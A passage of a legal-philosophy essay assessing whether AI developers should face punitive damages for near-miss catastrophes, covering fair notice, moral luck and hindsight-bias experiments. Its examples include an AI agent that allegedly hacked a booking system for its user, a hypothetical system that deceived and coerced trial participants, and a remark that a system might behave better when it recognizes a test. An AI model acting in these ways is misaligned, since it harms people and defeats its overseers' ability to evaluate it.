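Hart argued that the threat of punishment can make people think harder before they act. Punishing a developer that acted in good faith may therefore serve a purpose, even though a penalty cannot make anyone weigh a danger they have not seen. A developer that expects to be punished for a bad estimate has a reason to let outsiders check it, if it could have known about the rule in advance.

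For the same risk, Weil's rule charges a careful developer as much as one that ignored its own report. This is not so unfair if the charge is a price, because precautions that cut the careful developer's risk from 1% to 0.2% would also cut its charge from $10 billion to $2 billion. It is much harder to defend as a punishment, because the court would be condemning the two developers equally.

However, retributivists cannot simply acquit the careful developer. It knew about the remaining risk as clearly as the developer that ignored the report did, and it could have chosen not to release the system. If the benefits did not justify a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, releasing the system was still reckless.

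## Checking that the developer had fair notice

A developer can know that its system is dangerous but not that a court will charge it for a catastrophe that never happens. Suppose the company in the clinical-trial case trained its model in 2025 and deployed it in 2026, the participants fell ill in 2028, and a jury added the $2 billion in 2030, the first award of its kind. The company will correctly say that nobody could have looked up that penalty in 2026.

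According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), federal legislation on AI is moving slowly, so people who want redress soon will mostly have to sue under existing law. A first award is likely to come from such a suit. The article gives the example of a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The agent's developer might expect to pay for the missed class, but not for everything else the agent might have broken into.

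### Why the rule has to come first

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic explanation of the problem with retroactive rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He thought of law as the attempt to govern people's conduct by rules, and a rule made today cannot govern what someone did last year. He counted retroactive rules among eight ways a ruler can fail to make law. But he accepted some retroactive laws, such as a statute validating marriages whose certificates lacked a required stamp because the state's printing press had broken down. That statute wrongs no one, whereas a retroactive punishment takes something from people who had no chance to avoid losing it.

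Retroactive compensation is less troubling. The trial participants have already lost $10 million, and the court has to leave that loss with them or move it to the developer. A new rule making the developer pay regardless of fault would surprise the developer, but the participants had no warning either and did not choose to deploy anything. By contrast, the court would impose the $2 billion only because of a choice the developer made, and in 2026 the developer had no rule from which to learn what that choice might cost.

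Calling the award a price does not solve the problem, because people need to know a price before they decide. A city that let people park free and then billed them a year later would treat them unfairly, even if the bill was exactly what the space was worth.

Deterrence theorists have their own reason to want notice, since a penalty invented in 2030 cannot have made anyone more careful in 2026. They could argue that developers who expect courts to penalize them later will take care before any rule exists. This might work for a small and predictable extension of the law, but it works badly when the penalty could be anything from zero to the whole value of the company, because developers cannot weigh such an uncertain amount against the cost of a safety test.

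### What American courts require

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass "ex post facto" (after the fact) laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase listed four kinds: laws that, after someone has acted, make an innocent act a crime, make a crime more serious, increase the punishment, or make it easier to convict by changing the rules of evidence. The ban would stop a legislature from passing a law in 2030 that made the 2026 deployment a crime. But it covers criminal legislation, and Weil proposes civil awards, which courts might create themselves.

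The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar principle to judges in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). In 1960 two Black college students sat down in the whites-only restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. The state convicted them under a statute against entering land after the owner had forbidden it, although nobody had forbidden them to enter. South Carolina's highest court upheld the convictions by reading "entry" to include refusing to leave, which no court in the state had done since the legislature passed the statute 95 years earlier. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a court may not punish past conduct under a reading of a criminal statute that is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law.

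Two of the Court's reasons would help an AI developer. The first is that a narrow statute gives people a false sense of security, whereas a vague one at least warns them that it might cover them. The usual American rule on punitive damages is fairly narrow, because it requires malice or recklessness. A developer that was careless but not reckless could conclude from that rule that it might have to compensate people but would not be punished. The second reason concerns the state court's broad reading of "entry", which it had borrowed from civil trespass cases. The Supreme Court answered that someone who knows he can be sued for staying on another person's land has not been warned that he can be convicted for it. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows it can be sued for injuries has not been warned that it can be punished for a catastrophe.

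The students had also testified that they expected to be arrested. The Court thought this irrelevant because fair warning depends on the law, not on what a defendant expects. So a company that warned its investors of enormous liability can still object that the law gave it no notice.

The Court was more permissive in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in 1994, and Bowdery died 15 months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's supreme court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his murder conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was fair because modern medicine had made the rule obsolete, most states that had recently considered the rule had dropped it, and no Tennessee court had ever decided a murder case by it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing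 that people are entitled to a warning of what the law is, not just a warning that it might change.

A first near-miss award against a careless developer would probably fail even the majority's test, if that test applied. American courts regularly enforce the requirement of malice or recklessness, so it is not obsolete like the year-and-a-day rule. Weil's economic case against the requirement would not change this, because the Court asks whether a change is defensible by reference to earlier law.

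*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) concerned a civil remedy. A co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, a machine operator in Texas. While her case was on appeal, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed victims of discrimination to claim compensatory and punitive damages. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the new damages did not apply to her case. *Workplace Labor Update* (1994), a bulletin from the law firm Venable, told employers that for events before the Act, claimants could still get only the traditional remedies, such as reinstatement and back pay.

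Harassment was already unlawful when it happened to Landgraf, so Congress had changed only the liability for it. The Court still presumed that Congress had not meant to increase liability for past conduct. Congress can overcome that presumption with explicit language, within constitutional limits, but the Court thought that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. The presumption also protected employers from the new compensatory damages, so American law treats retroactive compensation as less suspect than retroactive punitive damages, but not as harmless.

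The most useful case for the developer is *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore paid about $40,000 for a new BMW in Alabama and later discovered that the company had repainted it before the sale, at a cost of about $600. The company's policy was not to disclose repairs that cost less than 3% of a car's price. A jury awarded Gore $4,000 for the lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's supreme court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court threw out the reduced award. It held that people must have fair notice of both the conduct that can be punished and how severe the penalty may be.

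BMW had little notice that its policy could be punished, or how severely. Alabama's maximum fine for similar conduct was $2,000, and the Court knew of no earlier decision suggesting that the policy might bring a multimillion-dollar penalty. Months before Gore's trial, another Alabama jury had considered the same policy and awarded no punitive damages. The Court added that a large corporation is as entitled to notice as a poor individual, and accepted that an executive could reasonably have read several states' disclosure statutes as permitting the policy. The $2 billion would surprise an AI company's lawyers just as much, because they would look first at the fines in existing statutes.

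The lawyers could have found one warning, though. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, three years before Gore's case, the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award partly because of the loss the defendant's scheme would have caused if it had succeeded. Potential harm can therefore count toward punitive damages. But TXO had deliberately schemed against Alliance, so the decision does not give a developer notice that it might have to pay for an unintended danger to strangers.

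### What the developer could not have known

The developer might not have known that its conduct was wrong, that it was unlawful, or how much it could cost. These are separate complaints, and the defendants in the four cases had different ones.

| Defendant | Knew it was wrong? | Knew it was unlawful? | Knew how severe the sanction could be? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in *Bouie* | It was not wrong | No | No | Convictions reversed |
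| Rogers | Yes | Yes | Not that it would count as murder | Conviction upheld |
| Landgraf's employer | Yes | Yes | No | New damages did not apply |
| BMW | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Award struck down |

A developer that ignored its own report of a 0.2% risk is most like Rogers on the question of wrongdoing. It did not need a statute to know that hiding a serious danger from the people exposed to it was wrong. It also knew that it could be sued if its system made trial participants ill. But tort law had never let people sue over a danger that had not injured them, so the developer had less reason to think it was breaking the law toward everyone else. It also could not have known how large the award would be.

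A developer that misjudged the risk in good faith has a stronger complaint about being punished than one that knew it was doing wrong. A developer that took every available precaution and thought the benefits justified the risk has the strongest complaint.

### Obvious wrongs and new rules

Weil's defenders can answer that nobody needs a statute to know that endangering the public is wrong. Three justices made a similar argument in *Bouie*, where they did not believe anyone could have thought the statute allowed people to stay on someone's property against the owner's wishes. The majority disagreed, but it also said that the rule requiring fair notice was particularly compelling because the students who had stayed had done nothing immoral. A reckless developer can't say it did nothing immoral, and it could have avoided punishment by not doing what it knew to be wrong.

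This is a good reason to let a court punish a reckless developer under a slightly new rule, but not to impose a sum the developer could not have imagined. Everyone knows that punching a stranger is wrong, but someone who does it can still fairly complain if a judge invents a life sentence for it afterwards.

Another reply is that every new rule has to be applied to someone first. The majority in *Rogers* argued that common law develops through cases and would stop developing if judges could never apply a new rule to the parties in front of them. Scalia's dissent offers a helpful answer by distinguishing between applying the law to new facts and changing the law that covered those facts. When a court decides for the first time that a company owes reasonable care to people its AI system deceives, it applies an existing duty to new facts. But a court that awards punitive damages without malice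 or recklessness abandons a rule that protected the defendant when it acted.

A court could also announce the new rule without applying it to the case at hand. Scalia pointed out that most states that dropped the year-and-a-day rule did so by statute or for future cases only. In the clinical-trial case, the court would order the $10 million in compensation and warn that developers who deploy dangerous systems from now on may owe damages for near misses. But other courts would not have to follow the warning, because it did not decide the case, so it would carry less weight than a statute. The participants would not receive the $2 billion, but their claim to it was weak.

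Even an ordinary judgment gives notice to everyone who reads it. In *Gore*, the Court thought it significant that BMW had not continued its policy after a court found it unlawful. Once a court has punished one developer for a near miss, that developer's competitors can hardly claim surprise if they take the same risk, and neither can the developer itself if it leaves the system running.

### Announcing the rule by statute

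Legislatures can avoid most of the problem. Weil recommends a statute that credibly announces strict liability and punitive damages before the first case in which either might apply. In an online post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggests that state legislatures could tell their courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms. He also helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, which he explains in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Under the bill, a developer would have to pay if a claimant showed that a human who did what the AI system did would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen that conduct. Someone who enrolled patients by deceit and coercion would have committed a tort, so a developer could learn from the bill that it might owe the trial participants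 compensation, but not that it might have to pay for a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the development of the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters suggest that the law take effect 90 days after enactment.

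Developers would know the threshold and the standard of liability in advance, which is the kind of notice *Gore* requires. But the bill has no clause on punitive damages or near misses. The clinical trial, with 100 sick participants and $10 million in losses, would fall below every threshold. The bill would make a developer pay for a catastrophe after it happened, when Weil expects the company to be bankrupt. A legislature that wanted Weil's rule would have to add it to the bill.

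A statute on near-miss penalties would also have to decide what to do about models that developers had already released. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would apply to any harm after it takes effect, "regardless of when" the developer built or released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within the 90 days. One that has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, cannot recall them. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that strict liability will push developers to make models safe before release, but it can't do that for models already released. Covering earlier releases is defensible in a bill about compensation, since victims need someone to pay them, but in a statute on near-miss penalties it would punish companies for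 releases they could no longer undo.

A law can also give developers notice that their liability is limited. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters, such as those that kill 100 people, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. If a state passed such a law, a developer that relied on it would have an even stronger claim than BMW had that its punishment came without fair notice.

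Existing statutes give less warning than Weil would like. California's and New York's laws impose fines for breaching duties about safety protocols. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the institute's second bill. It makes producers pay for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so producers had about two years to prepare. But it compensates victims rather than punishing producers. None of these laws gives a developer notice that it may owe damages for a catastrophe that did not happen.

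A new statute would also have to give developers some idea of how large an award could be. If it only told juries to multiply the risk by the harm, the award for a $1 trillion catastrophe would be $200 million if the jury put the risk at 0.02% and $20 billion if it put it at 2%. Justice Stephen Breyer, concurring in *Gore*, wrote that legal standards need not be precise but must constrain a jury's discretion. The legislature could constrain it with a published method for estimating the risk and a maximum award, though a low maximum would weaken the deterrent.

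Until a legislature does this, the objection rules out the $2 billion for the 2026 deployment, even if the developer was reckless. A reckless developer could still owe ordinary punitive damages for how it treated the participants, because the law had long provided for them. The objection also rules out any punishment of a developer that was merely careless or that took every precaution. It still allows the court to order compensation, stop the use of the system, or punish the developer for keeping it in use after an announced rule takes effect.

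## Deciding how much luck should count

A developer that had fair warning can still object that the penalty depends on luck. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have an internal report that puts the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2%. Each ignores the report and deploys its system. Alder's system causes the catastrophe, Birch's makes 100 trial participants ill, and Cedar's hurts nobody. Under Weil's proposal, Alder loses everything it owns, Birch pays $2.01 billion and Cedar pays nothing, though all three made the same choice with the same knowledge.

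Lawyers for Birch, the developer in the clinical-trial case, can argue that it deserves much less punishment than Alder, because it caused no catastrophe, and hardly more than Cedar, which took the same risk. But the first argument helps Birch only if results affect what a wrongdoer deserves, and the second helps only if they don't, so a judge who accepts one has a reason to reject the other.

### Moral luck

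In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published an essay called "Moral Luck". Both questioned the principle, which most people accept in the abstract, that we should judge people only for what they control. *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* (Zipursky 2008) retells Nagel's best-known example, in which a man leaves his baby in the bathtub to answer the telephone. He has been careless if the baby is fine and has done something far worse if the baby drowns, although he had no control over which happened once he left the room. Philosophers call luck in outcomes like this "resultant luck".

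Nagel thought that ignoring results was not enough to save the principle that we should judge people only for what they control. Luck also affects the temptations people face, the temperament they are born with and the causes of their choices. If we set aside everything a person does not control, he thought, almost nothing is left to judge. Yet the principle still seems right whenever we think about a particular case, and he left the conflict unresolved.

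Williams was more interested in how people see their own actions. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Similarly, Alder's executives ought to feel something that Cedar's need not. But people try to comfort the lorry driver, and nobody thinks his regret is a reason to punish him, so a court that wants to punish Alder more than Cedar needs a further argument.

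### The case for equal desert

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that results never affect what a person deserves. On their view, desert depends on the risks people believe they are imposing on others and their reasons for imposing them, so Alder, Birch and Cedar would all deserve the same.

Alexander and Ferzan's view rules out Birch's defence that the catastrophe never happened, but it doesn't otherwise support Weil's proposal. They think that mere negligence deserves no punishment. They also judge a developer by the risk it believed it was taking, while Weil's jury estimates the risk it should have believed it was taking. If Birch had sincerely put the risk at 0.02%, they would judge it by that figure.

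On one view, people become culpable when they unleash a risk they think they can no longer control. A company running a model on its own computers would then have unleashed only the risk of harm the model might do before anyone switches it off. A company that publishes the model's weights gives up control at once, so it could be more culpable for the same model.

David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) gives a simpler case. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, and the law punishes Dee far more severely. Lewis goes through the usual purposes of punishment and finds that none explains the difference. The two men are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and punishing either would express the same abhorrence. The law can't deter success separately from the attempt, because people who attempt murder don't make a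 separate choice about whether to succeed.

Lewis then considers several excuses for the law's leniency toward Dum. One is that punishment only has to cancel the criminal's gain, and a failed attempt brings none. He replies that punishment has purposes besides deterring calculating criminals. The excuse is even weaker for a developer like Cedar, which keeps the revenue from a risky release that went well.

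Another excuse is that success is evidence of a more determined attempt. Lewis agrees that determined attempts deserve more punishment, but he thinks success is too unreliable a sign of determination. If old people turned out to be more determined criminals on average, it would still be unjust to give them longer sentences because of their age.

A near miss is some evidence that a developer was careless, but it isn't proof. Suppose half of all developers take good precautions and have a 5% chance of a near miss, while the other half don't and have a 10% chance. Two-thirds of the near misses will then come from the careless half, so a court that treated every near miss as proof of carelessness would be wrong one time in three. A near miss does give the court a good reason to examine better evidence, such as the company's own test records.

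### The case that results matter

The retributivist Michael Moore argues in *Placing Blame* (1997) that culpability, such as consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough to deserve some punishment, but that causing the harm makes a person deserve more. He relies partly on how guilt feels. Someone who has killed a child by careless driving feels much guiltier than someone who drove just as carelessly and hit nobody, and Moore takes such feelings as evidence of what people deserve.

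Moore's other argument starts from Nagel's point that luck affects everything people do. If Dee's success doesn't count because he did not fully control it, his decision to shoot doesn't count either, since he did not control his upbringing or the quarrel that made him angry. Nobody would then deserve anything. Since Moore thinks people do deserve punishment for their choices, he concludes that they can deserve it for things they did not fully control.

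Lewis has a good reply to this, although he was not answering Moore. Suppose two people would both become wicked if tempted, and only one is tempted. They end up with different characters and have done different things. Dee and Dum don't differ in this way, because hitting or missing doesn't change either one's character or actions. So someone can accept that luck shapes our choices and still deny that it matters what happens after we make them.

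Zipursky thinks the dispute arises because people treat responsibility as one thing when it has two dimensions. One is how much fault a person's conduct shows, and here Alder, Birch and Cedar are equal. The other is whether an event counts as something that person did, and only Alder caused a catastrophe. On this account, blaming someone for an event requires both fault and a link between the event and the person.

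Lewis's view suggests that calling the catastrophe part of what Alder did is only a matter of wording, since Alder's part ended when it pressed a button. He grants that Dee invaded his victim's right not to be harmed and that Dum did not, but he thinks "a killing" only describes the shot by its effects, and the two shots were otherwise alike. Zipursky disagrees, because the norms for how we treat one another prohibit injuring people, and injuring someone includes the injury itself. He also rejects the suggestion, which he finds in David Enoch and Andrei Marmor's work, that blame for results is only a useful practice built on blame for fault. In *The case against moral luck*, Enoch and Marmor (2007) accept that a fatal accident seems to make reckless driving morally worse, but argue that it does not.

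An AI system that acts on its own makes Zipursky's link harder to establish. When a driver hits a pedestrian, nobody else's conduct comes between the driving and the injury. But Birch's system chose to deceive the participants without anyone at Birch telling it to. One could say that Birch released a system that injured people, as an owner might release a vicious dog, but not quite that Birch deceived them. If so, even Alder's link to its catastrophe is weaker than Dee's link to the killing, and results should make somewhat less difference among developers than among gunmen.

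### Fate and Fortune

Tort lawyers make a version of the same argument. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance away from the road at a shop window. Fate hits a motorcyclist and faces a $5 million claim, while Fortune drives on without incident. Waldron questions whether such a system is just in itself, given that drivers rely on insurance to soften its effects. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law For Egalitarians*, also doubt that it is fair and reject its defenders' corrective-justice theory.

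Insurance reduces the effect of luck on what Fate and Fortune finally pay, because both pay much the same premium before the accident. No insurer can do this for a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the gap Waldron objects to, between what lucky and unlucky AI developers pay, would be as large as a company's entire wealth. A compulsory fee like the one Trout proposes would narrow that gap, because all three companies would pay in advance.

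Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, reply that people can be responsible for a wrong even if they did not control everything relevant about the situation. They think any law that lets wronged people seek redress must depend partly on whether carelessness happens to cause damage. Fortune, whose carelessness caused none, has wronged no one in the way that matters to tort law, so nobody needs redress from him.

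This is a good defence of the $10 million that Birch owes its trial participants, but not of the $2 billion, which doesn't compensate anyone who was injured. Under Weil's award, who pays depends on luck, since Cedar pays nothing. The award also charges Birch for harm that luck prevented, whereas Fate pays for harm he caused.

Goldberg and Zipursky also describe "compliance luck", which is luck in whether a person who tries to meet the law's standard succeeds. A clumsy driver who tries hard may still fall short of ordinary care, and tort law makes him pay. They think courts can sensibly judge conduct by such external standards. A small laboratory has bad compliance luck if it does its best but misses a danger that a better-staffed one would have caught. It is fair to make the laboratory compensate the people it hurt, but much harder to say that it also deserves punishment.

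### Lewis's lottery

Lewis rejects every other excuse for treating Dee and Dum differently, then suggests his own, that we punish attempted murder with a lottery. He first describes an open lottery, in which each offender faces the same risk of death that he imposed on his victim. If that risk was 80%, he draws from ten straws, eight of them short, and dies if he draws a short one. If it was 40%, four of the ten straws are short.

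Lewis then changes the lottery step by step, arguing that no step makes it less just. An official could draw the straws before the trial and announce the result at once. The winners could serve a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters to them. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime and see whether the victim's stand-in died. Finally, the state could use the outcome of the original crime instead, as the law already does. A criminal whose victim died has lost the lottery, and one whose victim lived has won and serves the short sentence.

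So Dee is no more guilty than Dum. They received the same punishment, a risk of death, and Dee was unlucky. Lewis presents an argument over whether this is equal treatment. One side says that when we can't divide a burden, we willingly draw lots for it. The other finds it hard to see what could be less equal than killing one man and soon freeing the other. Lewis thinks the defender of the lottery is winning the argument, but that justice is somehow on the other side. He concludes of existing practice that "most likely it isn't" just, "but I don't understand why not."

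The near-miss award is a lottery too, particularly in the $20 billion version, where one developer in ten pays for the nine who escape. Lewis mentions a military precedent, the decimation of a mutinous regiment, in which every soldier faced a one-in-ten chance of death. If his defence works, Birch cannot complain that it paid and Cedar did not, because both faced the same one-in-ten chance of paying.

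Weil's proposal lacks some features of Lewis's lottery, however. Lewis's criminals know about the lottery when they commit the crime, which is why he can compare them to volunteers. A developer that deployed its system before any court or legislature announced the award did not know it was entering one. In Lewis's final version, the court also does not have to estimate the risk, because a more dangerous shot automatically brings a greater chance of losing, whereas Weil's jury still has to estimate the 0.2%.

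The third difference is the most serious. People who took equal risks must have equal chances of losing, and basing awards on near misses doesn't ensure this. A clumsy system that cheats at recruitment may cause ten near misses for every one that a patient system causes, even if both carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. The developer of the patient system will probably never have to pay. Raising the award against that developer tenfold to compensate would bring it to $200 billion, which a company worth $100 billion couldn't pay.

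A legislature that liked the lottery could improve it by having an agency pick one release in ten at random, investigate how much risk the developer took and charge accordingly, whether or not anyone was hurt. Nobody would think that the companies it picked were guiltier than the others. Lewis worries that people make this mistake under existing practice, when they conclude from a victim's death that the killer was more wicked. His re-enactment is also more realistic for software than for a shooting, because investigators could run the same system many times in a simulated trial. However, a system that recognized the simulation might behave better during it.

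### Whether escaping was luck

Dum's victim may well have survived by a fluke. But if 500 developers each took a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, on average 499 would avoid one. Alder was therefore very unlucky to cause a catastrophe. Birch didn't need good luck to avoid one, so it is an exaggeration to say that only luck saved the world from Birch's system.

This remains true after the near miss. Suppose one deployment in ten goes wrong as Birch's did, or worse, and every catastrophe would start that way. The chance of a catastrophe once a deployment has gone wrong like this is then 0.2% divided by 10%, or 2%. The term "near miss" suggests a much higher chance.

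But the principle that we are to blame only for what we control doesn't depend on probability, since an event can be very likely and still be outside a person's control. The man with the 500-chamber revolver is as reckless when nothing happens as he would have been if the stranger had died, and we already considered the odds when we judged how reckless he was. The low probability therefore gives Birch a reason to ask for a smaller penalty than someone who took a 50% risk, which Weil's calculation already allows for, but no reason to ask for a further reduction because the catastrophe didn't happen.

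It does affect which way a court should correct the inequality. If Alder and Cedar deserve the same punishment, we can raise Cedar's or lower Alder's. In the case of attempted murder, it seems natural to raise Dum's, since he tried to bring about the worse result. None of the three companies wanted a catastrophe, and conduct like theirs nearly always ends without one, as Cedar's did. Lewis expects that if the law ignored success, the punishment would fall somewhere between the severe one and the lenient one. For developers, I expect it to be nearer the lenient end, because far more of them end up like Cedar than like Alder.

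### What each view means for the penalty

If results don't affect how much punishment a developer deserves, Birch cannot defend itself by pointing out that the catastrophe never came. Cedar then deserves the same punishment as Birch, as does any other developer that knowingly took this risk without a near miss. That doesn't excuse Birch, since a thief still deserves punishment when other thieves go free. But a legislature that takes equal desert seriously would want a rule that also reaches Cedar, and Weil's rule cannot, because it requires an injured claimant. The legislature would also have to accept that Alder, after a disaster equivalent to 100,000 deaths, deserves no more punishment than Cedar, though Alder owes far more compensation.

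If results do matter, Birch deserves less punishment than Alder. The 0.2% measures the risk that all three companies took, so multiplying by it makes no allowance for Birch's escape, even though a defender of the award might point out that it reduces the penalty from $1 trillion to $2 billion. Any allowance has to show up as a difference between Birch's penalty and Alder's. Alder loses the $100 billion it is worth, and Birch's $2 billion is well below that. A $20 billion penalty would narrow the gap. If near misses were so rare that deterrence required the whole $100 billion, a company that made 100 people ill would lose as much as one that caused the catastrophe, which Moore could not accept.

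| View | Alder (catastrophe) | Birch (near miss) | Cedar (no harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results don't matter | Same punishment as the others | Same punishment as the others | Same punishment as the others |
| Results matter | The most | Less, but something extra for the 100 participants | The least, for the risk alone |
| Lewis's lottery | Same risk of a heavy penalty, and loses | Same risk, and loses if the near miss is the draw | Same risk, and wins |
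| Weil's proposal | Loses everything | $2 billion on top of compensation | Nothing |

Cedar receives some punishment in every row except Weil's, since even the winners of Lewis's lottery serve a short sentence. Criminal codes reduce the penalty for a failed attempt by very different amounts, so they don't settle how much to reduce Birch's penalty either.

### Whether the intuition is reliable

Moore's case depends heavily on the feeling that a wrong is worse when its result is terrible. Psychologists have tested how stable that feeling is. Kneer and Machery report in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) that in Fiery Cushman's experiments, published in 2008, the outcome strongly affected how much blame and punishment people assigned, but barely affected whether they called the act wrong or impermissible. Cushman's results led him to propose that people use two different processes to make these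 judgments.

Kneer and Machery suspected that the result depended on how researchers asked. In most studies, each person reads one story, so nobody can compare the lucky agent with the unlucky one. In their adaptation of Nagel's example, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she takes a phone call, and returns after five minutes to find him drowned. Beth does the same but finds her son standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 Americans recruited online each read about one mother and rated her from 1 to 7. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

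The table shows how much the outcome changed the ratings, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The last column shows what share of the people who read both stories gave the mothers identical ratings.

| Judgment | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
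| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people could compare the mothers, most thought them equally to blame, but fewer thought they deserved equal punishment. In a third experiment, the researchers asked 89 people whether the mothers should get the same judgment. About 87% agreed that they were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. Kneer and Machery, unlike Cushman, found that judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of wrongness, while judgments of punishment did not.

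To find the cause of the difference among people who see only one story, the researchers asked 566 people how likely an accident had been. The average answer was 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, although the two had done the same thing. The accident seemed more likely once it had happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. People therefore thought Anna should have known more about the danger than Beth, although they did not think she had.

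Another experiment, with 254 people, is closer to the developer's case. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had trouble with lead and doesn't test the paint. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is harmless. People again judged the toymaker more harshly when children died.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments on 2,043 people. In the first, 169 people read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides to spend the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version of the story the river stays low, and in the other a storm that nobody saw coming floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the flood rated the farmer as more negligent, more blameworthy and much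 more deserving of punishment. Almost all of the effect on blame came from hindsight, because knowing about the flood made people think she had had less reason to feel safe. Hindsight and judgments of negligence together accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment.

When 84 other people compared two such farmers side by side, more than 60% blamed them equally, but only 49% gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that for ordinary people, deserved punishment depends on results, so punishing Anna more is not an error. But they think some of the very large effect among people who saw only one story is an error, because the effect nearly halves when people see both.

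### What the experiments can show about desert

Such experiments can show what people think a wrongdoer deserves, and under what conditions, but not whether they are right. Moore could say that the 64% who treated the mothers alike were mistaken, and Alexander and Ferzan could say the same of every participant if all of them had punished Anna more than Beth.

The findings affect how much weight the feeling deserves as evidence. People seem to blame someone more for a bad outcome largely because they misjudge how likely it was. Anyone who cites that feeling to show that Alder is more to *blame* than Cedar is therefore relying on a reaction that mostly disappears when people compare the two. People still want to punish more for a bad outcome after making the comparison, which helps Moore, though this may have another source. Lewis imagines gods who demand blood only when they have seen innocent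 blood shed, and notes that the public or the victim's relatives could take their place. People may want to punish Anna more because they feel a death calls for some response, whatever she deserves.

The wording of the questions also matters. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which Beth did too. On Zipursky's account, the two mothers are equally to blame for that, but only Anna is to blame for a death. A participant who agreed with Zipursky could have given both mothers the same rating, so the experiments don't refute him. Kneer and Skoczeń make a related point about Cushman, who asked about "blame" where later researchers asked who was "blameworthy".

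The finding about hindsight is the most useful one for a court, because jurors in Birch's case will see one developer and one outcome, like the people who read only about Anna. It's hard to predict which way hindsight would push them, because in the stories someone died or nobody was hurt, while in Birch's case limited harm happened and the catastrophe didn't. Jurors may overestimate how dangerous the system was because participants got sick, or underestimate it because no catastrophe followed. Weil told AXRP that, looking back, the risk of the worse harm is in some sense zero, and jurors would have to put that thought aside.

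A judge could ask the jurors to imagine Cedar, which had the same report, made the same decision and hurt nobody, and to say what they would do to it. Kneer and Skoczeń found that thinking about a different outcome only partly reduced the distortion. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did little better, and in their experiment with 175 people the outcome still clearly affected how likely they thought the flood had been. The most effective remedy was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. Courts sometimes do this, and it works when scientists can estimate the probability, as they can for a river. Experts would disagree about the probability for Birch's system, and the jurors would have to choose between them after learning what the system did.

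## Setting the severity by comparison with existing law

Suppose a judge decides that Birch, the developer in the clinical-trial case, deserves some punishment for the catastrophe it risked. Weil's formula sets the amount at $2 billion, but the judge also has to know whether that is harsh by ordinary standards. The usual way to find out is to look at what the law imposes for similar conduct. Hart's limits on punishment call for this comparison, and the Supreme Court made one in *Gore* when it looked at Alabama's fines.

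Existing penalties are only evidence of what is fair. Legislatures set some of them decades ago, without AI in mind, and may have set them too low. But someone who wants a penalty far outside the usual range ought to explain why this case is different.

### Punishing a crime that failed

Weil's own comparison from criminal law is attempted murder. Attempts are the most familiar example of punishment for harm that never happened, and American states often punish them almost as severely as completed crimes. Many of their rules come from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the American Law Institute adopted more than 20 years before publishing this edition. By 1983, 34 states had enacted new criminal codes that borrowed something from it.

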